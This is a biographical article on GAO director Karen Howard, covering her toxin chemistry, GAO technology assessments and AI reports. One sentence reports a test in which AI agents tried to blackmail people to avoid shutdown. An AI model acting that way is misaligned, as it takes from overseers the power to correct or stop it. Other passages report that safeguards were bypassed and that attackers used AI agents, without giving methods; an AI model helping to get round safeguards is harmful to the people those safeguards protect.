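# Karen L. Howard: career and technology assessments at the US Government Accountability Office

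## Who is Karen Howard, and how did a chemistry teacher come to advise Congress?

Karen L. Howard is an environmental chemist and a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the nonpartisan agency that audits and investigates for the US Congress. She oversees scientists and engineers in its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA), which studies new technologies and explains them to legislators. She taught high school chemistry and biology for 12 years, then completed a doctorate and joined GAO in 2007. She was its acting chief scientist for most of 2023. In December 2025, GAO listed her as the contact for its short paper on the malicious use of generative AI.

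### GAO and its science team

GAO is part of the legislative branch. Members and committees of Congress ask it how the rest of the federal government is performing, and its staff answer with reports, testimony and briefings. Much of this work is auditing, which checks where money went and whether programs did what Congress funded them to do. Timothy Persons (2019), then GAO's chief scientist, told a House committee in *Science and Technology* that the law gives the agency unique access to government information, including classified material. In 2026 GAO requested a budget of $860 million, enough for 3,210 full-time posts, according to FedScoop, a news site on federal technology. That is roughly 450 fewer posts than it had at the end of fiscal 2024.

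GAO took on scientific work gradually. Congress once had its own body for judging new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in fiscal 1996. GAO began producing the same kind of report, called a technology assessment, in 2002. Both agencies used the term for a long study of what a technology can do, its benefits and problems, and what policymakers could do about it. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), a progress report to Congress, the agency hired its first chief scientist in 2008. It took a major step in January 2019, when the comptroller general, GAO's head, set up STAA. Persons testified that this was a response to the congressional negotiators who settled that year's spending bill for the legislative branch, who had encouraged GAO to create a new science office. Executive Gov (2019) reported at the launch that STAA would help Congress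 oversee federal spending on science, lay out policy options for emerging technologies, and run a laboratory for new auditing methods.

It was not yet certain that GAO would keep this role. In October 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which studies how government runs, published a review of the scientific help available to Congress. It found gaps in four of the six kinds of support it examined: short-to-medium-term reports, consultation, contact with outside experts, and "horizon scanning", the search for technologies that may matter years from now. The academy considered a new agency but preferred to strengthen existing bodies, including STAA, and add an advisory office. If it had favored a new agency and Congress had agreed, GAO might well have lost technology assessment just as Howard was becoming one of the people in charge of that work.

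STAA grew quickly instead. In December 2019 Persons told the House committee that the team was at about half its planned size. In its 2025 report, GAO put the staff at 49 in 2019 and projected 175 for 2025, including 42 PhDs. That projection dates from March 2025, and GAO as a whole has shrunk since the end of fiscal 2024, so the team may never have reached 175. In the same report, GAO assessed its own work and concluded that it had "substantially closed" the academy's four gaps.

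The July organization chart from GAO (2026) lists John Neumann as managing director of STAA and Sterling Thomas as the agency's chief scientist. Thomas, a geneticist by training, advises STAA and the audit teams but runs neither. Directors such as Howard rank below Neumann, and each covers part of the subject matter. Howard covers technology assessment. Her fellow director Candice Wright handles federally funded research, intellectual property and the commercialization of inventions, according to AGA's *Candice Wright*, a biography from an association of government accountants. The February chart from GAO (2026) does not include Howard because it names only the managing director of each subject team.

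GAO's leadership is less settled. Orice Williams Brown was acting comptroller general in February 2026. Eric Ueland, the nominee for the permanent post and a deputy director of the White House budget office, told senators in November 2026 that he would be impartial. Bracken (2026), in *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'*, reported that Senate Democrats objected to the selection process and to Ueland's ties to Russell Vought, the budget office's director, who has said GAO "shouldn't exist". The appointment matters for Howard, whose reports carry weight largely because they are nonpartisan.

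### Teacher and chemist

Howard earned bachelor's degrees in biology and secondary education at Penn State, according to the author's note to *The Double-Edged Sword of Emerging Technology*, an essay she wrote in 2023 for GovLoop, a website for government employees. She also holds a master's degree in education from Duquesne University and one in analytical chemistry from Youngstown State University. She began her career in the Seneca Valley School District, north of Pittsburgh, where she taught for 12 years, according to FedScoop's *GAO names Karen Howard as acting chief scientist*. Neither account dates her master's degrees, but she may have earned one or both while teaching, since Duquesne is in Pittsburgh and Youngstown is just over the Ohio line.

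Analytical chemistry is the study of what a sample contains and in what amounts. Howard continued in the field at the State University of New York's College of Environmental Science and Forestry, where she earned a doctorate in environmental chemistry. For four years there, she held a graduate research fellowship from the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research. Counting back from 2007, she would have arrived at the college in about 2003 and, if she went there straight from teaching, started teaching in about 1991.

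Two scientific papers from 2007 list Karen L. Howard and Gregory L. Boyer, a biochemist at the same college, as authors. The papers very probably came out of her doctorate, although the biographies do not mention them and the match is based on the name, the field, the date and Boyer's post. They are about microcystins, liver toxins made by cyanobacteria, the microbes often called blue-green algae. Microcystins are a growing problem in drinking water supplies around the world. The usual laboratory tests for them were slow and required a lot of handling, so Howard and Boyer wanted a faster one.

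They turned to matrix-assisted laser desorption ionization time-of-flight mass spectrometry. The chemist mixes the sample with a compound that absorbs laser light, dries a spot of the mixture on a metal plate and fires a laser at it. Molecules leave the plate with an electric charge and fly down a tube. Lighter ones arrive first, so the time of flight gives the mass, which helps identify the toxin. Measuring how much toxin is present is harder, because the signal's strength can vary a good deal between readings.

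The standard fix is to add a known amount of a similar substance to every sample and measure the toxin against it. Howard and Boyer (2007), in *Quantitative analysis of cyanobacterial toxins by matrix-assisted laser desorption ionization mass spectrometry*, tested four such substances and preferred nodularin, another cyanobacterial toxin. It worked better than a microcystin labeled with a heavy form of nitrogen, even though the labeled molecule behaves almost exactly like the ordinary one. For microcystin-LR in clean solutions, the signal rose in step with the concentration from 0.11 to 5.0 micromolar, and the method could detect the toxin down to 0.015 micromolar, or about 15 micrograms per liter. Material from the cyanobacterial cells interfered with the measurement, raising the detection limit almost fourfold, to 0.058 micromolar. Howard and Boyer still judged the method a workable alternative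 for field samples.

Their other paper, *Adduct simplification in the analysis of cyanobacterial toxins* (Howard and Boyer, 2007), deals with toxins that show up as several peaks of different mass. This happens because a toxin molecule in the instrument can pick up a hydrogen ion, but also stray sodium or potassium, forming combinations called adducts. Howard and Boyer found that adding a little zinc sulfate before the sample goes on the plate strengthened the hydrogen peak and suppressed the sodium and potassium peaks. It also made the readings more consistent. For microcystin-LR, the coefficient of variation, which is the scatter of repeated readings as a share of their average, fell from 31.1% to 5.2%. None of the other additives they tried, including salts of lithium, silver and copper and a different zinc salt, worked nearly as well.

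This is narrow, practical chemistry, but spending years finding out how far to trust a new instrument, and what causes its errors, is useful practice for judging other people's technologies.

### From drug prices to technology assessment

Howard joined GAO in September 2007, within months of the toxin papers, when the agency did not yet have a chief scientist. She started on the Health Care team, where she led reviews of federal drug pricing and of the approval processes of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines can be sold in the United States. These reviews examine how officials apply scientific evidence, so the reviewer has to understand the science and the administrative rules equally well. She returned to medicine in a 2022 GAO report on machine learning in medical diagnostics.

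GAO was meanwhile adding scientists. According to AGA, Persons joined in July 2008 after senior posts at the National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research-funding arm. In 2014 Howard transferred to the Center for Science, Technology, and Engineering, which housed this kind of expertise before STAA existed, and in 2016 she became an assistant director. Rascon, writing for the trade publication MeriTalk, says her field in that post was the physical sciences.

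When GAO set up STAA in 2019, Howard helped develop it, according to the GovLoop biography, which gives no details of her role. Persons and Neumann were the founding heads and managed the team jointly.

Her promotion to director is harder to date because the GovLoop note leaves it out. FedScoop reported in January 2023 that she had been director of science and technology assessment for three years, so she was probably promoted around the start of 2020, when STAA was a year old, though that round number could be off by several months. Either way, she led assessments through the team's years of fastest growth and was a director for about three years before she stood in as chief scientist.

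Howard has received GAO's Meritorious Service Award, a Distinguished Service Award and the Arthur S. Flemming Award. The Flemming Award, the one people outside the agency would recognize, is named for President Eisenhower's secretary of health, education and welfare and honors federal employees for outstanding work early in their careers. Her GovLoop biography gives no dates for the awards. It lists her workplace as GAO's field office in Huntsville, Alabama, about 600 miles from Washington.

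### Acting chief scientist, 2023

In January 2023 Persons left for the accounting and consulting firm PwC, and GAO made Howard acting chief scientist. Chuck Young, a GAO spokesperson, told FedScoop that she would fill the post "while we embark on a nationwide search". According to FedScoop, the job was to give GAO's teams technical guidance on subjects including nuclear engineering, radiation detection, nanotechnology, biomedical science and data analytics. No one person is expert in all of those, and Howard argued in her GovLoop essay that year that informed decisions on technology call for a team with many skills.

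Howard took over only part of Persons's position. He had been both chief scientist and one of STAA's two managing directors, and in June GAO (2022) still listed him and Neumann as the team's heads. Howard's title during 2023 was acting chief scientist and director, so she took on the advisory role and kept her existing rank within STAA. By the following February, GAO (2024) listed Neumann as the team's only head, with the chief scientist as a separate entry. GAO had separated the two roles, apparently while Howard was acting chief scientist.

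On December 4, about eleven months after Persons left, GAO (2023) announced that it had chosen an outsider, Sterling Thomas. He had been chief scientist for about six years at Noblis, a nonprofit research institute that works mainly for federal agencies. His doctoral research was on the mathematics of how genes signal to one another, and he had since worked on infectious disease, cyberattack detection and materials for hypersonic aircraft.

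The chief scientist's job became broader under Thomas. In Federal News Network's *Meet the new chief scientist at the government's premier oversight agency*, he explained that the previous chief scientist had dealt with much of the agency but concentrated on STAA, whereas he was responsible for science across all of GAO, including the teams that do ordinary audits. He presumably meant Persons, since Howard had only been acting chief scientist. He reasoned that almost every federal program now has some technical component that an auditor needs to understand. He was still involved with STAA. On a podcast the same December, the GAO host introduced him as someone who works there, and Thomas listed supporting that team among his duties (GAO, 2023). He also wanted STAA to publish more and faster without losing quality, and its scientists to speak at conferences and write for peer-reviewed journals,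 as Howard had done before she joined.

In the Federal News Network interview, Thomas also described a change in GAO's culture that he said happened before he arrived. Persons, Neumann and Howard were building the team in those years. GAO's reputation depends on its audits being right about what happened, but a report on an emerging technology also has to cover what may happen next, and it can go out of date even if it was never wrong. Thomas gave the example of generative AI, which he expected to look different in six months and different again in twelve.

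## How is a GAO technology assessment made, and which has Howard led?

STAA publishes technology assessments, two-page explainers called Science & Tech Spotlights, audits of federal agencies, and "On the Horizon" papers about long-term trends, according to GAO. Its staff also advise members of Congress directly. By GAO's March 2025 count, the team had issued 32 assessments, 53 Spotlights and 67 audits since 2019, and had given technical advice more than 90 times in 2024.

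These products differ mainly in speed and depth. A Spotlight usually takes three months and ends with questions for policymakers. GAO can give advice within a day, which may involve commenting on a draft bill or writing questions for a hearing. In 2023 and 2024, its experts commented on 17 pieces of draft legislation, on subjects from federal purchases of AI to training in quantum cybersecurity. An assessment takes much longer, and the one described below took 22 months.

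Audits usually end in recommendations. STAA's 67 audits contained 210, of which agencies had accepted 194 and carried out 94 by March 2025. For a 2023 audit, GAO staff bought 12 prenatal supplements and had a laboratory test them. Eleven contained more or less of at least one nutrient than the label claimed.

### Policy options and listed contacts

Assessments offer policy options instead of recommendations. Each option is a possible action, presented with its likely benefits and drawbacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022), the assessment of medical diagnosis that Howard led, includes an appendix explaining the practice. GAO does not rank the options, test how well they would work, or take a position on whether they would need new laws. GAO says it aims to give policymakers "a broader base of information for decision-making".

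GAO's technology assessments offer policymakers options rather than recommendations, partly because there is no standard for questions such as how fast hospitals should adopt a new scanner. In an audit, GAO can hold an agency to its legal duties and its own plans. The policymakers also include states, universities and companies, many of which do not answer to Congress as a federal agency does. Offering options probably helps GAO stay nonpartisan too. However, readers don't learn what GAO would do, and nobody can count how many options are carried out, as GAO does with its audit recommendations.

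It is also hard to tell who is responsible for an assessment, because GAO publishes as an institution. The best public clue is the contact line on the summary page. GAO's *Contact Us* page, as archived in January 2019, directs questions about a report to the person named there. For the 2022 assessment that was Howard, who also signed the letter to the members of Congress who had requested it. The report credits 22 other staff, starting with Hayden Huang, the assistant director, and Matthew Hunter, the analyst in charge. The contact line therefore shows that Howard was responsible for the assessment, but not that she wrote any particular passage.

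### The 2022 assessment of medical diagnosis

Five Republicans requested the study: Senator Richard Burr and Representatives Cathy McMorris Rodgers, Brett Guthrie, Morgan Griffith and Michael Burgess. They wanted to know how medical diagnosis could benefit from machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. GAO cited an estimate that diagnostic errors affect more than 12 million Americans a year and probably cost over $100 billion.

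GAO published the results jointly with the National Academy of Medicine, a nonprofit that advises on health. Howard signed the foreword with Michael McGinnis, a physician and senior executive at the academy. GAO wrote only Part One. Part Two is a separate paper that 13 authors wrote for the academy on what persuades clinicians to use these tools. Each organization reviewed its own part.

Work began in November 2020. Howard's team searched the scientific literature and interviewed officials at five federal agencies, seven companies developing diagnostic tools, three industry or professional groups and five academic researchers. In June 2021 it held a three-day online meeting of 16 experts, chosen with the academy's help. They included the cardiologist Eric Topol, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, a philosopher, an actuary, and employees of Google, Philips and Siemens. The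 team checked them for conflicts of interest and kept one who owned shares in companies making such tools, reasoning that the discussion would not focus on any particular product. It then merged duplicate policy ideas from those it had gathered, grouped related ones and dropped those outside the study's scope. The experts and four federal departments and agencies commented on a draft.

The team chose five diseases. Heart disease, cancer and COVID-19 were the top three causes of death in 2020, Alzheimer's disease is a leading cause of disability, and diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina, is the leading cause of adult blindness. Most available tools analyzed images, because hospitals already store scans in standard digital form. Tissue samples have to be mounted on slides and scanned before software can use them.

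GAO identified three benefits: earlier detection, more consistent readings and wider access to care. Much of the evidence came from people with a commercial interest. For instance, a company official described a place where non-specialists used the firm's software to screen for diabetic retinopathy, so that patients with early signs could see a specialist quickly, sometimes the same day. This is plausible and would matter a great deal to those patients, but the company was describing its own product. GAO acknowledged that it did too few interviews to generalize from.

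#### Why few doctors used the tools

A survey by the American College of Radiology found that about 30% of radiologists used AI, and that large practices were more likely to use it than small ones. Adoption of other tools varied. One company said most major US medical centers used its heart-monitoring software, while another had placed its COVID-19 screening device in only a few universities and research institutions.

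The main obstacle was proving that the tools worked. A tool that works on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's, so researchers need to test it on outside data, a step called external validation. GAO cited a review of 516 studies of image-reading algorithms in which only 6% had done this, but nearly all of those studies were early tests of whether an idea could work at all. According to the review, external validation would be excessive at that stage, as GAO noted in a footnote. The shortage of prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time instead of reanalyzing old records, was a better reason for doubt.

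Developers had trouble producing such evidence even when they wanted to. Hospitals were reluctant to share records because the data were private and valuable. Rigorous trials were expensive, and a company that paid for one might learn that its product did not work.

Other tools failed because they did not meet a clear medical need, or because they made clinicians log in to a separate system and repeat work. Doctors also wanted to understand how a tool reached its answer, though even its developer may be unable to. GAO's experts said that doctors routinely use technologies they cannot explain if their performance is well established. If so, better trials would probably increase adoption more than better explanations would.

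The last obstacle was regulation. The FDA decides whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell, but its reviews do not always cover what a hospital wants to know before buying, such as how the tool performs in ordinary use.

#### Three newer approaches

GAO also examined three approaches that developers could apply to many diseases:

- **Autonomous tools** would give a diagnosis themselves instead of advising a clinician. They could save patients a trip to a specialist, but are a poor fit for a disease such as Alzheimer's, where doctors disagree about the diagnostic criteria.
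- **Adaptive tools** keep learning from new patients. Most products in 2022 were "locked", meaning the manufacturer could not update the algorithm without FDA review. Learning could improve accuracy or tune a tool to a particular hospital, but poor data could make it worse. Two company officials favored periodic updates over continuous ones, since a developer can test each new version first.
- **Consumer-oriented tools**, such as watches that record heart rhythm, collect data between appointments and may help people who live far from a specialist. Some experts doubted that all of them improve health. The FDA does not review wearables that fall outside the legal definition of a medical device.

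#### The three policy options

The first option was evaluation. Policymakers could encourage or require tests across the full range of patients and settings where a tool would be used. This would expose bias and give doctors reason to trust the tool, but it would also add delay and expense. Industry officials suggested that independent parties might run or review the tests, because developers have a stake in the results.

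The second was data access. Policymakers could set common standards, reward sharing or build a "data commons", a cloud platform where researchers pool records. Hospitals might still refuse to take part, and curating the data would be expensive. The third was collaboration among developers, clinicians and regulators, so that tools fit the way clinics work. But doctors may not have time for this, and a tool designed with one hospital may not suit another.

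Of the three, evaluation addresses GAO's findings most directly, and it is the only one that might require companies to do something they would rather avoid.

#### What has changed since

The assessment came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and its account of regulation is now out of date. In 2019 the FDA had proposed letting a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out in advance how an algorithm may change after sale. The agency had not published draft guidance by March 2022. In December 2022 Congress added these plans to medical device law, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI software. The FDA can now approve planned updates together with the device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each one.

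The lack of real-world evidence has lasted longer. In a September 2024 Spotlight, GAO described most generative AI tools for health care as largely untested in real-life settings. It reproduced the Spotlight in its 2025 progress report.

### Howard's other assessments

The diagnostics study was the third in a series on AI in health care. Howard was also the listed contact for the second, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2020), on tools that help care for patients or run a hospital. Most of the clinical tools it described were not yet widely used; the exception was software for managing the health of whole populations. Some administrative tools, such as those that record notes or schedule work, were more widely used. The report offered six policy options, the last of which was to keep the status quo. The 2022 diagnostics study did not list that option.

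She was also the contact for two GAO reports on forensic algorithms, which help investigators judge whether evidence came from a particular person. The first, published in May 2020, explained how federal agencies use the algorithms. The second, *Forensic Technology* (2021), covered their accuracy and problems and offered three options: more training, standards for appropriate use, and more openness about testing and performance.

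Howard summarized both reports for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on January 24, 2024. Her written statement in *Forensic Technology* (Howard, 2024) covers three kinds of algorithm and is the fullest account of the subject under her own name.

Fingerprint software compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of candidates, which a human examiner then checks. In the FBI's internal test in 2018, the right person appeared on the list between 63.3% and 69.6% of the time. Examiners can also make mistakes, as several did in 2004 before the FBI jailed an innocent man for two weeks.

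Facial recognition works in much the same way. One study found an algorithm more accurate than 73% of trained analysts, and pairing the top algorithm with a trained person gave the best results. But the software returns candidates even for a bad photograph, and some analysts edit the image first, such as by adding open eyes over closed ones. Some programs are less accurate for certain demographic groups. The best programs have only a small gap in accuracy between groups, but a local police force may not be able to afford them, and one told GAO that it had chosen its software partly because of its low price.

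The third kind, probabilistic genotyping, is for DNA samples that are small, damaged or mixed. Its output is a likelihood ratio:

*probability of this DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same evidence if the suspect did not*

Howard warned that some investigators mistake the ratio for the chance that the suspect is guilty. But her statement makes a milder form of the same mistake by loosely describing the ratio as a measure of the probability that the person's DNA is in the sample. The 2021 report more accurately calls it a measure of the strength of the evidence. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 and that, before the test, any of 10,000 people, including the suspect, could equally well have left the DNA. The test raises the odds that the suspect left it from 1:9,999 to about 1:10, a probability of roughly 9%, so the suspect is still probably not the source even though the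 evidence is strong.

### Pandemic origins

Howard had testified a year earlier, on February 1, 2023, within weeks of becoming acting chief scientist. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee called her to explain GAO's new assessment of how scientists trace the origin of a pandemic. Griffith, one of the five who had requested the diagnostics report, chaired the hearing.

Her main point was that the science is already good enough. Researchers can compare a pathogen's genetic sequence with known ones, test blood for signs of past infection, and study how a virus spreads between laboratory animals. These methods have limits, and some genetic engineering leaves no readily detectable trace. But the experts GAO consulted did not consider technology the limiting factor, according to Howard (2023), in *Pandemic Origins*. Investigators more often lack early samples, because countries refuse access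 or nobody stored any. Databases are also incomplete. A 2017 study estimated that 99% of the records in GenBank, a major public collection of genetic sequences, did not give the specific place where the sample was taken. Investigators also need skilled colleagues from many fields, and funding for them tends to run out when a pandemic ends.

The assessment offered five options: international agreements on sharing samples, made before the next outbreak; common standards for databases; better software for searching them; support for a trained workforce; and a national strategy for origin investigations. Howard said that uncertainty remained about the first infections because early samples and data were missing, and she did not say where COVID-19 came from.

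Members of both parties drew on the report, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. McMorris Rodgers called it "perhaps the first stand-alone document" to treat the subject in great detail, and wanted a single official to be accountable for such investigations. The Democrats Kathy Castor and Frank Pallone cited its warning that harassment and political pressure could drive researchers out of the field. Another witness, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called the report "highly valuable" in written testimony. McMorris Rodgers hoped the hearing would inform a new pandemic preparedness bill. This is good evidence that legislators used Howard's work in their arguments, but it doesn't show that the work changed the law.

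### Is this enough for Congress?

Critics have long said that Congress understands too little about technology to regulate it. Matthew Mittelsteadt argued for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment in November 2022, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed (*FTX crash illustrates Congress’s weakness on tech. Here’s a solution*, The Hill). He called GAO's research "glacial" and said the agency had produced only five reports centered on AI.

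Persons, then still chief scientist, replied in The Hill that this picture was outdated. He wrote that GAO had hired more than 140 people for STAA since 2019, and that the team had issued 48 assessments and short explainers and worked with 23 congressional committees. This was a good answer to the charge that GAO lacked experts, but his reply was weaker on the other two points. He listed five AI publications, of which four were technology assessments and one was a framework for holding agencies accountable. He also said little about how long a report takes, and one of those four assessments, on diagnostics, had just taken nearly two years. GAO has since begun issuing shorter assessments more quickly, including some on generative AI.

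The argument continued in 2026. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called STAA "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old office. That office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, or roughly 33 a year. Up to early 2025, STAA averaged about five assessments a year, or 14 publications a year including Spotlights. The comparison is rough because the old office's output also ranged from quick responses to long studies, and because the figures leave out STAA's audits and private advice. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called STAA's expansion a positive step but argued that Congress needs more help, partly because the Supreme Court has limited how far agencies can fill in the details of vague laws. Kosar said the responsibility lies with Congress, which can make GAO's science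 team as large as it is willing to fund.

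## What do Howard and her reports say about AI, and what is her role now?

Howard has published very little about AI under her own name. Her broadest public statement on new technology, a 2023 GovLoop essay she wrote as acting chief scientist, mentions AI only once, in a list of exciting advances that also includes ocean energy, batteries and regenerative medicine. The rest of the essay is a general argument about how to handle any new technology. The reports that list her as a contact show how GAO has applied similar thinking to AI.

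### The argument of the 2023 essay

Howard believes that nearly every advance in science or technology brings both benefits and hazards. She argues that society often fails to look ahead and then has to react to unintended consequences that could have been foreseen. Because she thinks many of the harms are foreseeable, she concludes that analysis and planning should come before governments, businesses and households adopt a new technology.

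She gives two examples from GAO's work. Brain-computer interfaces, which let people control machines with their thoughts, could help paralyzed people move their limbs again or let soldiers control drones. But attackers might hack the devices, and using them to enhance some people's abilities raises questions of fairness. Her other example is equipment that captures carbon dioxide from power plants or the air. It could help with climate change and supply carbon for making concrete, but it is expensive and needs new infrastructure, and the communities where it is built may not accept it. For carbon capture, GAO also offered policy options, including more research funding, new standards and early work with those communities.

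The rest of the essay is about who should do the analysis. Elected officials often must make major decisions about science, but few are scientists, and Howard sees no quick substitute for years of training. They also receive a flood of information, some of it unreliable. She recommends a nonpartisan team with many kinds of expertise, such as STAA, which had nearly 150 staff at the time. The essay partly promotes her own office, but the problem she describes is real.

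The argument is harder to apply when people adopt a technology within months. GAO published its first full assessment of generative AI in June 2024, about 19 months after ChatGPT came out, and by then many people were already using such tools. Howard doesn't discuss what policymakers should do when a technology is widely adopted before it has been assessed. Her essay is also about adopting technologies rather than developing them, so it offers little support for slowing AI research.

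There is no known record of Howard's views on whether AI could cause human extinction, on a pause in AI development, or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. She has no known interviews or talks on AI since the essay, and her latest known statement in her own name is the January 2024 testimony on forensic algorithms. This is weak evidence of what she thinks, since a GAO director has good professional reasons to stay out of a political dispute.

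### The 2025 Spotlight on malicious use

Howard is the only listed contact for GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* on the malicious use of generative AI, published on December 15, 2025. It covers people who get AI systems to produce harmful content, reveal sensitive information or carry out instructions that the systems' developers meant to block. GAO concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to such misuse, even with safeguards.

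Its most contestable claim is that developers' incentives are "primarily focused on improving performance" and not on security problems such as malicious use. GAO made the claim in one sentence in a list of challenges and gave no evidence for it there, but it is plausible. Customers can see that a model writes better code, but they rarely notice an attack that a safeguard prevented. Much of the harm from misuse also falls on people who are not the developer's customers. GAO also noted that safeguards need continuous work and significant resources. Meanwhile, attackers' costs are falling. GAO cited an academic study that put the possible savings on phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal information, at more than 95%.

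Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In the spring, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held back a model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking abilities. Only a few government agencies, including the National Security Agency, had access. Anthropic was giving up sales, at least for a while, because of the risk of misuse, which is evidence against the view that companies always put performance first. But Axios also reported that OpenAI was quickly approaching federal, state and foreign government offices with a competing product. A company that holds back a model can lose customers to a rival, which is the kind of pressure GAO had in mind. The claim therefore seems reasonable as a description of the incentives, but not as a prediction of what every company will do.

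GAO ended the Spotlight with three questions for policymakers. None directly addresses how to change developers' incentives, for example by making companies liable for some kinds of misuse. This gap is surprising given the claim about incentives a few lines earlier.

GAO asked how benchmarks or auditing tools could promote security research and help fix vulnerabilities. In November 2026, GAO's assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which also lists Howard as a contact, reported that there were still no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defense. Without such criteria, it is hard for buyers to compare products and for developers to show that a new version is safer than the last.

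The Spotlight also raised the questions of which guidelines would best ensure responsible use and how closely AI systems follow existing guidance. Soon afterward, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, another GAO team reported that its investigators had bypassed the safeguards of the four most used AI platforms and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. That fits the Spotlight's conclusion about immunity, but it doesn't settle the argument about incentives. Safeguards may fail because companies spend too little on them, or because the problem is very hard whatever they spend. Officials from the companies generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety.

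The last question was what to do about malicious use as agencies and businesses build generative AI into their computer systems. It became more urgent within months, when an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned in June 2026 that AI models capable of overwhelming government and business defenses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). GAO's fullest response to that question is the November assessment.

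### Who led GAO's other work on generative AI

It is easy to credit Howard with too much of this work, because GAO has published several reports with similar titles and different directors in charge. The listed contacts are as follows:

- Brian Bothwell, then an STAA director, and Kevin Walsh, a director on GAO's information technology and cybersecurity team, are the contacts for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the June report on how generative AI works and what companies sell.
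- Bothwell and Walsh are also the contacts for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the October assessment of how companies train, test and release their models.
- For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the April assessment of environmental and human effects, the contacts are again Bothwell and Walsh.
- Candice Wright of STAA and Walsh are the contacts for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the July report on federal agencies, 11 of which reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier.
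- Sarah Harvey, another STAA director, is the only contact for GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on AI agents, published in September, which mentions a test in which agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

Harvey's Spotlight is the easiest to confuse with Howard's because the two came out three months apart in the same series. It also comes closer to the subject of alignment, so crediting it to Howard would give a wrong idea of what she has put her name to. The October 2026 test of AI platforms is also likely to be mistaken for her work because it covers the same subject as her Spotlight, but its contacts are Walsh and April Gamble.

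Walsh is the only director named on all four of the longer reports from 2024 and 2025. GAO now describes Bothwell as a former director. Howard may have taken over some of his subjects, which would explain why she is named on two generative AI publications from December 2025 onward, but GAO has not said so.

### The November 2026 assessment of AI and cybersecurity

Howard is one of the assessment's three listed contacts, with Walsh and Jennifer Franks, who directs GAO's Center for Enhanced Cybersecurity. EPTA, a network of organizations that advise parliaments on technology, lists STAA as the project leader in *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*. Howard was probably the director responsible for STAA's part, since Walsh and Franks both specialize in information technology and cybersecurity.

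EPTA puts the start of the project in May 2026, about six months before publication. That date is doubtful because GAO appears to number its projects in the order it opens them, and this one has a lower number than Harvey's Spotlight from September 2025. Work probably began by the middle of 2025, in which case the assessment took more than a year.

GAO's staff reviewed the literature and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They found that AI has mostly magnified familiar kinds of cyberattack. Attackers can use it to produce more convincing fraudulent messages and fake media, choose targets more precisely, and work faster and on a larger scale. GAO also described a newer trend of attackers using AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, to carry out several stages of an attack.

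Two incidents from 2026 illustrate this. In February a person with little skill used commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack, and reportedly broke into several devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In June investigators reported that an attacker had built a testing operation in which AI agents looked for ways to get malicious software past security products. The February case is more useful for policymakers because, although AI made the attacker more capable, ordinary precautions would probably have stopped much of the damage.

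Cybersecurity defenders have used some form of AI for decades. According to GAO, generative AI now helps them find flaws in source code, search large amounts of network data quickly, and adjust their scans as they learn of new vulnerabilities. But the tools are also new targets for attackers, and they may expose private data or rely on poor data. Experts told GAO about outdated rules, fragmented regulation, too little sharing of information, high costs, staff without AI skills, and tools that are hard to fit into existing systems. In the public summary of *AI and Cybersecurity*, released on November 20, GAO listed only tools that are hard to test and a shortage of data and guidance on using them as problems for defenders.

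GAO did not say in its summary whether attackers or defenders gain more. The National Academies, the scientific academies that advise the US government, published a rapid study called *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. It concluded that AI will probably favor attackers in the near term because it cuts the time and expertise an attack requires. Giovanni Vigna, an expert on the subject, said that investment and collaboration might later shift the advantage to defenders.

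GAO grouped its 16 policy options under four goals:

| Policy goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Better guidance and practices | Harmonize cybersecurity requirements; improve the sharing of threat information; close gaps in how organizations handle AI-related privacy risks; improve the use of basic security practices |
| More research | Study how to adopt AI safely for cybersecurity; research identity management for AI agents; expand environments for testing AI |
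| Control of AI tools throughout their use | Keep a predictable fallback for critical functions; require human authorization for consequential actions that AI initiates; buy AI products according to risk; validate the output of tools before and during deployment; evaluate whether AI tools add value; give a senior official responsibility for privacy risks; restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it has certification |
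| A stronger workforce | Maintain skills in current security practices; build AI expertise |

Seven of the 16 options deal with the AI tools that defenders use. GAO bases its reasoning partly on the difference between deterministic software, which follows strict rules and gives predictable results, and generative AI, which may respond differently to the same input. Under the fallback option, an organization would keep rule-based tools or manual procedures ready in case an AI system fails or behaves in ways its operators did not intend. This would be useful even if the AI usually worked well, though someone would have to pay for the older tools and keep staff who could run them.

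Human authorization is harder to get right. If AI agents can carry out much of an attack by themselves, a defender who waits for approval may act too late. But a defensive tool that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network could also do serious harm. A sensible rule would probably leave routine actions to the software and require approval only where a mistake would be very harmful, but someone would still have to decide which actions need approval.

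The certification option is the strictest on the list and the closest to the principle in Howard's essay that analysis should come before adoption. It would be difficult to carry out soon, because certification needs agreed tests and GAO had found that widely accepted criteria did not exist. If policymakers imposed the restriction before such tests existed, it could keep useful defensive tools out of important systems for years. They would do better to expand testing environments before or alongside it.

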